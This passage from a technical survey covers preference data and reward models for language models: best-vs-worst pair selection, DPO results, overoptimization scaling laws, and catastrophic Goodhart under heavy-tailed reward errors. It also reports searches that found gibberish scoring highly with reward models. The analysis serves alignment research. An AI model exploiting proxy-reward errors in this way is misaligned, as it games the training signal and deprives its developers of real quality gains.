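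Adding best-vs-random pairs reduced accuracy on human comparisons but improved best-of-64 selection. Many of the human pairs contain responses that the language model would rarely write, so accuracy on them is a poor measure of how well a reward model picks among the language model's own responses.

Across the datasets, West-of-N also improved reward models more than two other sources of synthetic pairs did. One asks a large language model to label pairs, and the other uses contrasting prompts to produce a good and a bad response. The gains were smaller where the judge was less accurate, as on the helpfulness data (66.9% accuracy).

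Two filters brought further gains. The first keeps only pairs on which the judge is confident, and the second drops pairs that the language model was unlikely to produce. The second filter improved accuracy on human pairs less than the first did, but it helped the reward model choose better responses from the language model's own samples. Repeating the whole procedure, with the new reward model as the judge and fresh samples from the trained policy, continued to improve best-of-64 selection but brought smaller gains on human pairs.

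Pace and colleagues also prove that if the judge's preference probabilities are within ε of the true ones on every pair, then as N grows the best-vs-worst label is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε. This assumption is strong because it rules out large errors on rare and strange responses, which are more likely to turn up when N is large. The experiments showed no sign that selection was exploiting the judge's errors up to N = 64.

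Later pipelines have used best-vs-worst pairs mostly for DPO. For reward models, the closest follow-up is by Pukdee and colleagues. In their experiments, the gold reward model that selected the pairs also labelled the test set, so the training labels were correct by the standard of the test. This may be why best-vs-random pairs did not lower accuracy in these experiments, although they did in those of Pace and colleagues.

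### DPO on the best and worst of many samples

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that DPO training on best-vs-worst pairs did not keep improving as N grew, although one might expect it to if the labels become more reliable. They sampled between 5 and 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with the reward model ArmoRM, and trained four Llama and Mistral models on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. They measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions.

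None of the four models improved steadily as N increased, and some got worse. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rate was 45.2% at N = 5, 46.9% at N = 20 and 43.0% at N = 60. It fell to 42.0% in a further run with N = 400.

To find out which pairs work best, Xiao and colleagues picked seven responses to each prompt by score: the lowest, the highest, the one nearest the mean μ, and those nearest to one and two standard deviations σ above and below the mean. These give 21 possible pairs, and training each of the four models on each kind of pair produced 84 models.

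Choosing the response at μ + 2σ and rejecting the one at μ − 2σ worked best in most cases, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 48.18% with these pairs. Pairs of two high-scoring responses did badly. With μ + 2σ chosen and μ + σ rejected, the result was only 34.63%. The next table gives win rates for the same model with 400 samples per prompt.

| Rejected response | Chosen: maximum | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
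| Minimum | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% | – |

When the chosen response is the maximum, results differ by less than one point whether the rejected response is at μ, μ − σ or μ − 2σ. The data are therefore stronger evidence against rejecting the extreme minimum than for rejecting at μ − 2σ in particular.

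Xiao and colleagues also tried rejected responses at μ − 3σ and μ − 4σ with 200 samples, and the results were within one point of those from using the lowest-scoring response. If scores are roughly normal, the lowest of 200 is on average only 2.7σ below the mean, so all three rules usually select the same response. The small differences then mainly reflect variation between training runs.

For practical use, they recommend taking the best of all N samples as the chosen response and the worst of a random five as the rejected one. This generally improved performance up to N = 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. They use the worst of five to approximate μ − 2σ, but under a normal distribution it averages only 1.2σ below the mean. At N = 400 the win rate was 49.1%, compared with a published 48.2% for DPO with five samples, so most of the benefit comes from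 avoiding the decline.

### Low training loss without a better policy

Xiao and colleagues recorded the training loss for six kinds of pair, and it was lowest when the maximum was paired with the minimum. The loss falls as the model gets better at separating the two responses, and a very good response is easy to tell from a very bad one, so these pairs soon stop influencing the model. The worst of 200 responses may also have obvious faults, such as repetition or an abrupt ending. The model can separate such a pair by learning to avoid those faults, which it rarely produces anyway, without learning what makes a good response better. The experiments don't test this explanation directly.

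Xiao and colleagues explain the result with extreme value theory. For normal scores, the gap between the maximum and the minimum grows roughly as 2σ√(2 log N), and they argue that the loss becomes flat when the gap is large. But they put the judge's scores into the DPO loss, which depends instead on how far the policy has moved from its reference copy. At the start of training the policy and its reference are identical, so every pair has a loss of 0.69 and the same weight, however far apart the judge's scores are. The loss can flatten only later, as the policy learns to separate the two responses in each pair.

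At the other extreme, when the maximum was paired with μ + 2σ, the loss hardly fell. Label noise may be one reason. If the judge's noise is normal and as large as the spread of the latent reward, two responses whose scores are one standard deviation apart are in the right order only 76% of the time, compared with 99.8% for a gap of four standard deviations. The responses may also be too similar, even when correctly ordered, for the model to learn much from them in one pass over the data.

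### What DPO results imply for reward models

In theory, DPO and reward models learn the same thing from independent chosen and rejected responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* proves that the policy with the lowest DPO loss is proportional to

reference(y) · [p⁺(y)/p⁻(y)]^(1/β)

This is also the policy that KL-penalized training would produce from the best-fitting reward model, whose score is log(p⁺/p⁻).

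The equivalence holds only at the optimum. Xiao and colleagues used β = 0.01 for three of their four models, which would raise the ratio to the 100th power, and they trained for only one epoch. Their policies probably stopped far from the optimum, at a point that depends on the learning rate and on which pairs the model separates first. DPO also changes the probabilities of the responses the policy generates, whereas a reward model only scores responses. A large N can therefore harm a DPO policy without harming a reward model trained on the same pairs.

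Reward models have not shown the same decline. Pace and colleagues saw gains grow up to N = 64, where DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct was already getting worse. Neither they nor Pukdee and colleagues trained a reward model on the best and worst of 200 samples.

The DPO experiments in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* agree with those of Xiao and colleagues about the chosen response. Each UltraFeedback prompt had five responses of different quality. With the worst response always rejected, improving the chosen response from low quality to the best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. Changing the rejected response while keeping the best one as chosen mattered less. Win rates ranged from 33.6% to 36.5% and were highest when the worst response was rejected. This last result is compatible with those of Xiao and colleagues, despite the apparent disagreement, because the worst of five responses is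 much less extreme than the worst of 200.

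## How much optimization a given number of comparisons supports

Scoring error starts to outweigh real differences in quality at a selection strength of roughly m = N/s, where the error s depends on how many labelled pairs the reward model was trained on. A developer who pays for twice as many pairs will want to know how much further to optimize and how much better the responses will get.

### The rise and fall of the gold reward

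In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far optimization can go before it makes responses worse. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of responses. It always preferred the one it scored higher. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these labels, then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies.

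The gold reward first rose and then fell as optimization continued. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted the gain in gold reward with two formulas:

best-of-m selection: gain = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b·log d)

The first formula, chosen using data up to m = 1,000, correctly predicted results up to m = 60,000. Under this formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and reaches zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the gain peaks at m = 64, it reaches zero at about m = 890,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the second formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold reward.

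Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to extrapolation error, meaning the proxy's failures on responses unlike its training data. Larger proxies had a smaller b. Policy size made little difference, with the gold reward peaking at almost the same KL divergence for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

They found no equally clean rule for the amount of data. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more data helped. Training for one pass on four times as many comparisons raised the gold reward substantially, but repeating the original comparisons four times did not raise it.

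### A bound from the number of comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose the missing rule for how much optimization a given number of comparisons supports. They derive it from a simple model in which optimization means choosing from a large pool of responses. Each response has a latent reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random share p of the pool is relevant, regardless of reward. The share p describes the overlap between prompts, so what is learned from the labels about a response is useful for every prompt if p = 1 but for only one prompt in 1,000 if p = 0.001.

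The developer picks n pairs without knowing the rewards and receives a label for each. A policy may then use the labels in any way, as long as its average KL divergence from the base policy is at most K. The base policy does not depend on the rewards, so its responses average μ. The theorem limits the gain over μ:

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pn)))

The proof has two halves. The first uses the closed form for KL-penalized training, which implies that no policy's average reward minus β times its divergence can exceed β log Z. If rewards are normal and measured from μ, β log Z equals σ²/(2β). Hence, for every β > 0,

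gain ≤ βK + σ²/(2β)

The right-hand side is smallest at β = σ/√(2K), where it equals σ√(2K). Mroueh proved the same bound for rewards with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's.

The second half counts responses. The n pairs contain at most 2n different responses, and the labels carry no information about any others, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. Let M be the highest value of r* − μ among the relevant responses in the data, or zero if none is positive. The gain cannot exceed the average of M. For any t > 0,

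exp(t · E[M]) ≤ E[exp(tM)] ≤ (1 + 2pn) · exp(t²σ²/2)

The first step is Jensen's inequality. The second replaces the maximum with a sum over all the responses in the data, each of which is relevant with probability p. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[M] ≤ log(1 + 2pn)/t + tσ²/2

and the best choice of t turns the right-hand side into σ√(2 log(1 + 2pn)). The argument doesn't depend on how the developer trains the reward model, and it holds for accurate labels and for labels with Bradley-Terry noise.

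### Coming close to the bound

To show that the bound has the right form, Aouad and colleagues describe a dataset that nearly reaches it. They take about √(2n) responses and compare every pair, so 300,000 accurate comparisons give a complete ranking of 774 responses. For a new prompt, the policy draws up to e^K of the relevant ranked responses at random and returns the best. Its divergence is at most the logarithm of the number drawn, which keeps it within K. When K and p√(2n) are large, the gain is close to

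σ√(2 · min(K, log(p√(2n))))

For a fixed p, this is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound when n is large. When the labels are noisy, each response is ranked by the share of its comparisons that it wins, and the loss from ranking errors approaches zero as n grows.

The gap is wider at practical sizes. With p = 1 and n = 300,000, the best of 774 normal draws averages about 3.2σ above the mean, while the upper bound is 5.2σ. The guarantee also requires p√(2n) to be at least 4, so with 300,000 comparisons the overlap p must be at least 0.5%.

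Aouad and colleagues conclude that the budget K should grow like log(pn). A smaller budget wastes information in the labels, and a larger one risks overoptimization. This gives a growth rate but doesn't determine the budget itself. For 61,000 pairs and p = 1, setting K to the logarithm in the lower bound gives an m of about 950, while using the logarithm in the upper bound gives about 330,000.

A different analysis supports the logarithmic rate. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far best-of-m selection falls short of a good comparison policy when rewards are bounded. One term in the bound shrinks as 1/m, because more draws are more likely to include a good response. The other grows as ε√m, where ε is the reward model's root mean squared error on the base distribution. Apart from logarithmic factors, the m that minimizes the bound is therefore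 proportional to ε^(−2/3). If ε falls as 1/√n, as it does in many simple estimation problems, this m grows as n^(1/3) and its KL divergence grows as one third of log n. If s also falls as 1/√n, the KL divergence at the threshold N/s grows as half of log n.

None of these arguments determines how much optimization to apply, so a developer has to measure it. Gui and colleagues prove that if the average latent reward, plotted against proxy rank, rises to a single peak and then falls, the best-of-m curve also has at most one peak. In that case, the developer can increase m until another draw no longer helps, then stop, because quality will not rise again at larger m.

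### Why the theorem gives a plateau

The bound on the gain levels off once K passes log(1 + 2pn), but it never falls. In the construction, the proxy reward of a response is its average latent reward given the labels. A policy's latent reward therefore equals its proxy reward on average, so optimizing the proxy harder cannot lower the average latent reward. The declines that Gao and colleagues measured must come from proxies that overrate some responses.

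*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses a similar selection problem and reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. Under its conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that optimizes a fixed objective over outcomes causes a catastrophe unless the designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The main difference is that Marklund and colleagues assume most outcomes are far worse than the status quo, so optimizing an uninformative objective usually ends badly. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, an uninformed choice averages μ, the same as the base policy.

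For language models, the milder assumption is reasonable as long as the policy returns responses that the base model would plausibly write. Best-of-m selection guarantees this for moderate m, but reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty can produce text that the base model would never write, and most such text is worthless.

### Testing the law on 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A small chat model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They divided each prompt's responses into 300 non-overlapping pairs and labelled the pairs with the gold model. Training sets ranged from 600 comparisons to the full 300,000.

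They then evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-m selection reached at any m up to 8,192. Some runs used exponential reweighting in place of best-of-m selection. Others used noisy labels, which reversed about a third of the preferences.

Fitted separately for each setting, a constant plus a multiple of √(log n) explained 95% to 99% of the variance in peak gain across ten training-set sizes n. For the 0.6B proxy with accurate labels and best-of-m selection, this fit had an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for a fit in √n and 0.571 for a fit in n.

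A fit in log n was almost as good, with an R² of 0.990. With noisy labels, it was slightly better than √(log n) for this proxy (0.954 against 0.951). Statistical tests did not distinguish between the two forms in any of the four settings with the 0.6B proxy, but they favoured √(log n) for both larger proxies when labels were accurate.

The forms √(log n) and log n are hard to tell apart over this range. If both curves pass through the same points at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise between those points. Going from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons would add another 59% of that rise under √(log n) and 74% under log n. The difference also matters for the theory, since an exponential upper tail would produce a ceiling proportional to log n.

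The experiment also departs from the theorem's assumptions in several ways:

- **Prompts and comparisons increased together.** Every prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The gains may come from the variety of prompts more than from the number of comparisons.
- **No response appeared in two pairs.** In the theoretical model, such data reveal only which response won its pair, and the winner of two averages 0.56σ above the mean. The achievable gain would then stay at 0.56σ however large n became. The measured growth must come from the network applying what it learned from some responses to others, which the model leaves out.
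- **The KL divergence was limited.** At m = 8,192 it is 8.0. With p = 1, the upper bound would therefore stop rising at about 1,500 comparisons. For it to keep rising up to 300,000, p would have to be below about 0.5%, and nobody has measured p.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that gains grow very slowly with data, roughly logarithmically. It is weaker evidence that the theorem explains why.

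### Best-of-N pairs

The theorem assumes that the developer chooses pairs without knowing the rewards. Best-of-N data violate this assumption because the chosen response was selected for its high reward. With N = 16 and an accurate judge, its reward averages 1.77σ above the mean, so the proof can't treat the 2n responses in the pairs as ordinary draws.

Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive data collection to future work, but a small change to their proof covers this case. Instead of the responses that end up in pairs, count all nN responses that the judge saw. The language model wrote them before the judge scored any, so their rewards are ordinary normal draws, and the labels say nothing about responses outside this set. The same steps then give

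gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + pnN))

when the rejected response comes from the same N draws. If it is a fresh draw, N + 1 replaces N. The KL half of the bound is unchanged. The next table gives the data half for n = 300,000.

| Overlap between prompts | N = 2 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 5.16σ | 5.55σ | 5.79σ |
| p = 0.001 | 3.58σ | 4.12σ | 4.44σ |

N appears only inside the logarithm, so raising it from 2 to 16 has the same effect on the bound as collecting eight times as many ordinary pairs. For p = 1, this adds 0.39σ. Getting the full increase also requires raising the KL budget by up to log 8, or about 2.1. If K is already below log(1 + 2pn), a larger N doesn't change the bound.

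The ceiling is higher because the judge makes more comparisons. Picking the best responses for n pairs by tournament takes n(N − 1) comparisons. The original bound for that many ordinary comparisons is at least as high as the new one, so best-of-N selection does not raise the ceiling for a given number of comparisons.

The batch size N does change what a reward model can learn from separate batches. Suppose the model has to learn about each response individually. The data contain no comparisons between winners of different batches, so the model cannot rank them, and the best policy returns any relevant winner. Its gain is 0.56σ for N = 2, 1.77σ for N = 16 and 2.34σ for N = 64, and more batches do not increase it. A real reward model generalizes from one response to another, so it should fall somewhere between this case and the upper bound. Measuring where would require repeating the experiment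 with larger N and recording the gold reward after optimization.

### When rewards are not normal

The counting argument works for any reward distribution. With p = 1, the labels cannot support a better average response than the best of all nN draws. The reward of that best draw depends on the distribution's tail, as the table shows for n = 300,000.

| Latent reward | Average maximum, N = 2 | Average maximum, N = 16 |
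|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Normal, measured from the mean | 4.8σ | 5.2σ |
| Exponential | 13.9 | 16.0 |
| Power law, P(r* > t) = t^(−3) for t ≥ 1 | 114 | 228 |

The normal figures use the constants in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026). They are lower than the bounds of 5.16σ and 5.55σ because √(2 log(nN)) overestimates the maximum, even for millions of draws.

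*Extreme bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2014) shows that, for a power-law tail with α above 1, the average maximum of k draws grows as k^(1/α). Raising N from 2 to 16 therefore multiplies the ceiling by 8^(1/α), which is 2 for α = 3 and 2.8 for α = 2. Multiplying the number of pairs by 8 has the same effect. With such a tail, increasing either n or N would help far more than the √(log n) law suggests, if the reward model could identify the best responses.

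The KL half of the bound also depends on the tail. For tails between normal and exponential, Mroueh proves an upper limit of σ√(2K) + cK, where c depends on how slowly the tail falls. For a power law, the average of exp(r*/β) is infinite, so this method gives no upper limit.

Aouad and colleagues compared their gold scores with a normal distribution, using all 8,192 responses to each of four test prompts, and found that the scores departed from normal, particularly in the tails. All four distributions had a longer tail on the side of low scores, with skewness from −0.75 to −0.22. This gives no sign of a power law among the best responses, but four prompts are a small sample, and skewness depends on both tails. The gold scores also come from a trained reward model. If its training flattened the differences between excellent responses, its scores would have a short upper tail even where the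 actual differences in quality were large.

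## Heavy-tailed reward errors and the KL penalty

If the latent reward has a power-law tail, the KL half of the bound on the gain no longer applies, and a reward model's errors can cause a similar problem. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the latent reward plus an error and ask whether a KL penalty makes the proxy safe to optimize. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base distribution, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that distribution.

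### High proxy reward from rare responses

The proof builds such a policy directly. Let T(t) be the probability that a response from the base distribution has a proxy reward above t. Choose a constant c and a high level t, and raise the total probability of responses above t from T(t) to c/t. Keep the relative probabilities the same within the group above t and within the group below it. Every response in the upper group scores more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average. The cost is

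KL ≤ (c/t) · log[(c/t) / T(t)] ≤ (c/t) · (−log T(t))

For a heavy-tailed distribution and any positive a, −log T(t) is below a·t once t is large enough. The KL penalty is then below a·c. Because a can be arbitrarily small, the penalty approaches zero as t grows.

Suppose the proxy reward follows the power law T(t) = t^(−3) for t ≥ 1, which gives it an average of 1.5, and let c = 10. The last column of the table gives the limit σ√(2·KL) for a normally distributed latent reward.

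| Level t | Share above t, base | Share above t, new policy | Average proxy reward | KL divergence | Largest possible gain in latent reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^(−9) | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 | 0.55σ |
| 100,000 | 10^(−15) | 0.01% | 16.5 | 0.0024 | 0.07σ |
| 10 million | 10^(−21) | 0.0001% | 16.5 | 0.00003 | 0.008σ |

The average proxy reward can also grow while the divergence shrinks if c rises with t. With c = √t and t = 1 million, one response in 1,000 scores above a million, the average is about 1,500, and the divergence is 0.034.

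Kwa and colleagues show that a language model can carry out this policy. They multiply each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, and the model samples each next token with the probability that the reweighted responses imply. The KL divergence between the new and original distributions over responses then equals the divergence between their reward distributions.

They also prove that if the latent reward is light-tailed, its average approaches the base average as the KL divergence goes to zero. They call the combination of unlimited proxy reward and no real gain "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

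With lighter tails, the same method requires a larger KL divergence. If the proxy reward has an exponential tail with scale 1, raising the average by 10 this way requires a divergence of about 10 at any high t. If the proxy reward is normally distributed, the required divergence grows in proportion to t.

### What training would do

KL-penalized training can also produce policies other than these. With a heavy-tailed proxy, the average of exp(r/β) is infinite for every β, so the objective has no maximum and many sequences of policies raise it without limit. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence both grow during training, which would allow the latent reward to improve.

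They are more worried about training that caps the divergence or adjusts β to hold it near a target. A divergence of 4 could raise the mean of a normally distributed latent reward by up to 2.8σ. Under the power law above, the same divergence could put about a tenth of all responses above a proxy reward of one million. Optimizing only the proxy would therefore use almost all of the allowed divergence to produce these extreme proxy rewards. Passing the average reward through a bounded function does not help either. The policy can then get nearly all the available reward with almost no divergence, so every near-optimal policy stays close to the base distribution and gains almost nothing in quality.

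Strictly speaking, a model that writes responses of limited length has a highest possible reward, so its rewards can't be heavy-tailed. The theorem still approximately applies if the power law holds for values up to the largest in the table.

### Light tails and independent errors

If the error is light-tailed and independent of the latent reward, the KL penalty works as intended, because the latent reward has the same distribution under the policy as it would without error. Kwa and colleagues conclude that lowering β then raises the average latent reward without limit, provided that the latent reward has no upper limit. This holds all the way to β = 0 only if the tails are lighter than every exponential, as normal tails are. With an exponential tail of scale s, no optimal policy exists once β is s or less.

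Two further theorems replace the KL penalty with a threshold. Suppose a system picks a response at random from those with a proxy reward above t, and that the error is again independent of the latent reward.

If the error's tail is lighter than every exponential and drops off smoothly enough, the average latent reward of accepted responses grows without limit as t rises. If the error is subexponential and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the latent reward, this average returns to the base average. Subexponential is a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. It means that when the sum of two independent draws is very large, this is almost always because a single draw is very large.

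The next table gives one example of each. In both, the latent reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The normal error has the same distribution, and the power-law error exceeds x with probability x^(−3) for x ≥ 1.

| Threshold t | Average latent reward, normal error | Average latent reward, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

With normal error, on average, half of any high score reflects real quality. With power-law error, a score above 100 is almost equally likely whether the latent reward is −1 or +1, because the error must exceed 101 in the first case and 99 in the second, and those probabilities are nearly the same. A score above 100 therefore gives almost no information about quality, though a score above 4 still gives some.

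El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) independently reached a similar conclusion in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful, and prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which form applies.

### Unbiased errors that depend on quality

Independence is a strong assumption, but the result can fail without it, even if the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the latent reward V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise.

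A response outside the band can exceed a high threshold t only if V does, and the probability of that is roughly exp(−t²/2). Inside the band, the wider error raises the probability of exceeding t to roughly exp(−(t − V)²/8). Almost all accepted responses therefore come from the band, and V can never average more than 1. The paper gives the limit of this average as 0 as t grows, but the factor exp(tV/4) inside the band makes higher values of V more likely, so the limit is 1. The average is about 0.57 at t = 10 and 0.96 at t = 100. The counterexample still works, because the average latent reward stops growing, whereas with independent error it would grow without limit.

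If the noisy band instead covers V between −2 and −1, the limit becomes −1, which is worse than choosing a response at random. This agrees with the theorem of Gui and colleagues that selection ends at the quality level where normally distributed error has the largest spread.

KL-penalized training fails in the same way. With the noisy band between −2 and −1, the optimal policy for β = 1 has an average latent reward of 0.72. For β = 0.5, the average is −0.60, because 80% of the policy's responses come from the band. Without any error, the averages would be 1 and 2. Every tail in this example is at least as light as that of a normal distribution.

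Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, study two other kinds of dependence. In one, the goal and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. If a is larger than b, the average goal among responses scoring above m grows like

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The numerator is the covariance between the proxy and the goal. If the two are jointly normal, optimizing the proxy can therefore lower the goal only if they are already negatively correlated among ordinary responses, which a developer would notice.

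In their other case, the goal is exponential with mean 1 and the error has a power-law tail, with the largest errors on the worst responses. As the score threshold rises, the average goal falls toward zero, its minimum, instead of returning to 1. If the error exceeds x with probability x^(−2), responses scoring above 100 have an average goal of about 0.0001. With the lighter tail x^(−3), the average is 0.000001. The lighter tail lowers the average more because a large error is then stronger evidence of a bad response.

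Dependence between the error and the true reward may also explain why the gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured rose and then fell. Light-tailed, independent error would not produce a fall. Since public reward models look light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues suspect that high errors go along with features that make responses worse. They add that better searches might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models might have differed from the public ones.

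### Measurements of reward tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models from 2023, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter sequences written by Llama-7B-chat.

They examined the scores with two standard tools, the Q-Q plot and the Hill estimator. A Q-Q plot compares a sample's quantiles with those of a reference distribution and gives a straight line when they match. The Hill estimator divides the largest values by a threshold and averages the logarithms of the results. For a power-law tail t^(−α), this average should settle near 1/α as the threshold changes.

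The OpenAssistant scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on Llama's text both looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, with one outlier, and the Hill estimate stayed near 0.20 for the highest values but fluctuated elsewhere. The test on Llama's text is more relevant, since a developer would start training from a language model, not random tokens.

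Samples of this size reveal little about events rarer than one in 30,000, and the proof relies on much rarer ones. The researchers therefore also used an optimization method from adversarial-attack research to search for high-scoring token sequences. The best sequence scored 2.2377, compared with an average of 0.3329 for Llama's text, and its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.70.

A policy that returned this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35. Its average reward would rise by 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), or 0.019, although the paper reports 0.026. With the same divergence, a policy could instead return the best of 1.7 million draws.

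This calculation suggests that adding a single response to the policy raises the KL-penalized reward only if the response's reward advantage exceeds β times its negative log-probability. For the sequence above, the ratio of reward advantage to negative log-probability is 1.90/1,340, so adding it would raise the penalized reward only if β were below about 0.0014. In a heavy-tailed distribution, this ratio has no upper limit.

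Newer work has found worse failures but has not settled whether reward errors are heavy-tailed. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reports that an automated search found meaningless text that a top-ranked reward model scored above strong reference answers. Under a KL penalty, such text is dangerous only if its score is high relative to its improbability. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Wrong answers often had more variable scores than right ones, which is new evidence that reward errors depend on whether the answer is right.

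Estimating the shape of a tail is difficult even with a large sample. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated the tail shape γ (positive for power laws) of toxicity scores for text from four language models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise γ by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.10 requires at least 1,570 tail values in each sample, or about 31,000 prompts if the tail is the top 5% of scores.

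Bounded scores also produced a false sign of heavy tails. The toxicity classifier outputs probabilities, and fits to these gave γ between 0.9 and 1.2, which would indicate very heavy tails. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log odds, the estimates at the 99th percentile fell to between −0.18 and 0. Kwa and colleagues used unbounded scores, so this problem does not affect their measurements.

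The term "heavy-tailed" can also mislead, because *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses it for a different property. The paper rescales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and calls a distribution heavy-tailed when many responses score close to the maximum.

### Why best-of-m selection is less exposed

Best-of-m selection can't make any response more than m times as likely. In the first row of the power-law table, responses with a proxy reward above 1,000 become 10 million times as likely, so matching that increase by selection would take at least 10 million draws. Selecting the best of 10 million draws has a KL divergence of 15.1, compared with 0.15 in the table. Even selecting the better of two draws has a divergence of 0.19, and it raises the average proxy reward only from 1.5 to 1.8.

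KL divergence allows such extreme changes because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. A ratio of 10 million has a logarithm of 16, so if it applies to 1% of responses, it adds only 0.16 to the KL divergence. Rényi divergence of order q is stricter because it averages the ratio raised to the power q − 1 before taking the logarithm and dividing by q − 1. For the same policy, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 11.5. Mroueh bounds the Rényi divergence of best-of-m selection, and the bound is at most log m for every order above 1.

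Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use this to limit how much reward selection can gain. They assume sub-Weibull rewards, which means that the probability of a value beyond t is at most

2 · exp(−(t/K)^θ)

for some scale K. A normal reward has θ = 2, an exponential one has θ = 1, and values below 1 allow heavy tails. Best-of-m selection then gains at most an amount of order (log m)^(1/θ).

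For example, suppose a reward exceeds t with probability exp(−√t), so that θ = 1/2. The 1 − 1/m quantile is (log m)², or about 48 for m = 1,000. This tail is heavy enough to allow catastrophic Goodhart under a KL penalty. With c = 10 and t = 1 million, a policy gains 10 units of proxy reward at a KL divergence of 0.01.

The bound applies to the proxy reward, not the latent reward. It also excludes power laws, whose tails are too heavy to be sub-Weibull. Selection therefore does not produce unlimited proxy reward at vanishing divergence, but its latent reward can still fall back to the base average at large m when the error is heavy-tailed. Gui and colleagues prove that if the latent reward is bounded and the error has tail x^(−α), the remaining gain in latent reward eventually shrinks like m^(−1/α). With α = 3, each thousandfold increase in m then divides the gain by ten.

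The return can be too slow to matter. Their simulations used up to 512 draws, with errors from Student's t distribution, whose degrees of freedom equal α. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, quality peaked and then fell at all six noise levels. With 30, quality was still rising at 512 draws, even though that tail is also a power law.

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi penalty during training. Under a limit on Rényi divergence of order q, the best policy multiplies the base probability of a response with reward r by (r − cutoff)^(1/(q−1)), and gives zero probability to responses with rewards below the cutoff. For order 2, this factor grows linearly with the reward, while under a KL limit it grows exponentially.

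To test this, they trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on a small reward model's scores and used a stronger reward model as the gold reward. To make the tails heavier, they raised the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. The gold reward rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but usually rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10.

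Raising scores to a power does not change their order, so best-of-m selection would return the same responses with the transformed scores. The collapse under the KL penalty must therefore come from the larger gaps between scores. However, the comparison somewhat favours the Rényi penalties because all runs used β = 1. Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence, so the same β restrains the policy more under a Rényi penalty.

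### Targets learned from best-of-N pairs

When the rejected response is an independent draw, the log N ceiling rules out catastrophic Goodhart for a reward model that has learned the target exactly. But a trained network's outputs can exceed that ceiling. If its errors are heavy-tailed, the proxy reward is too, and the largest errors are bigger than any value the bounded target can take.

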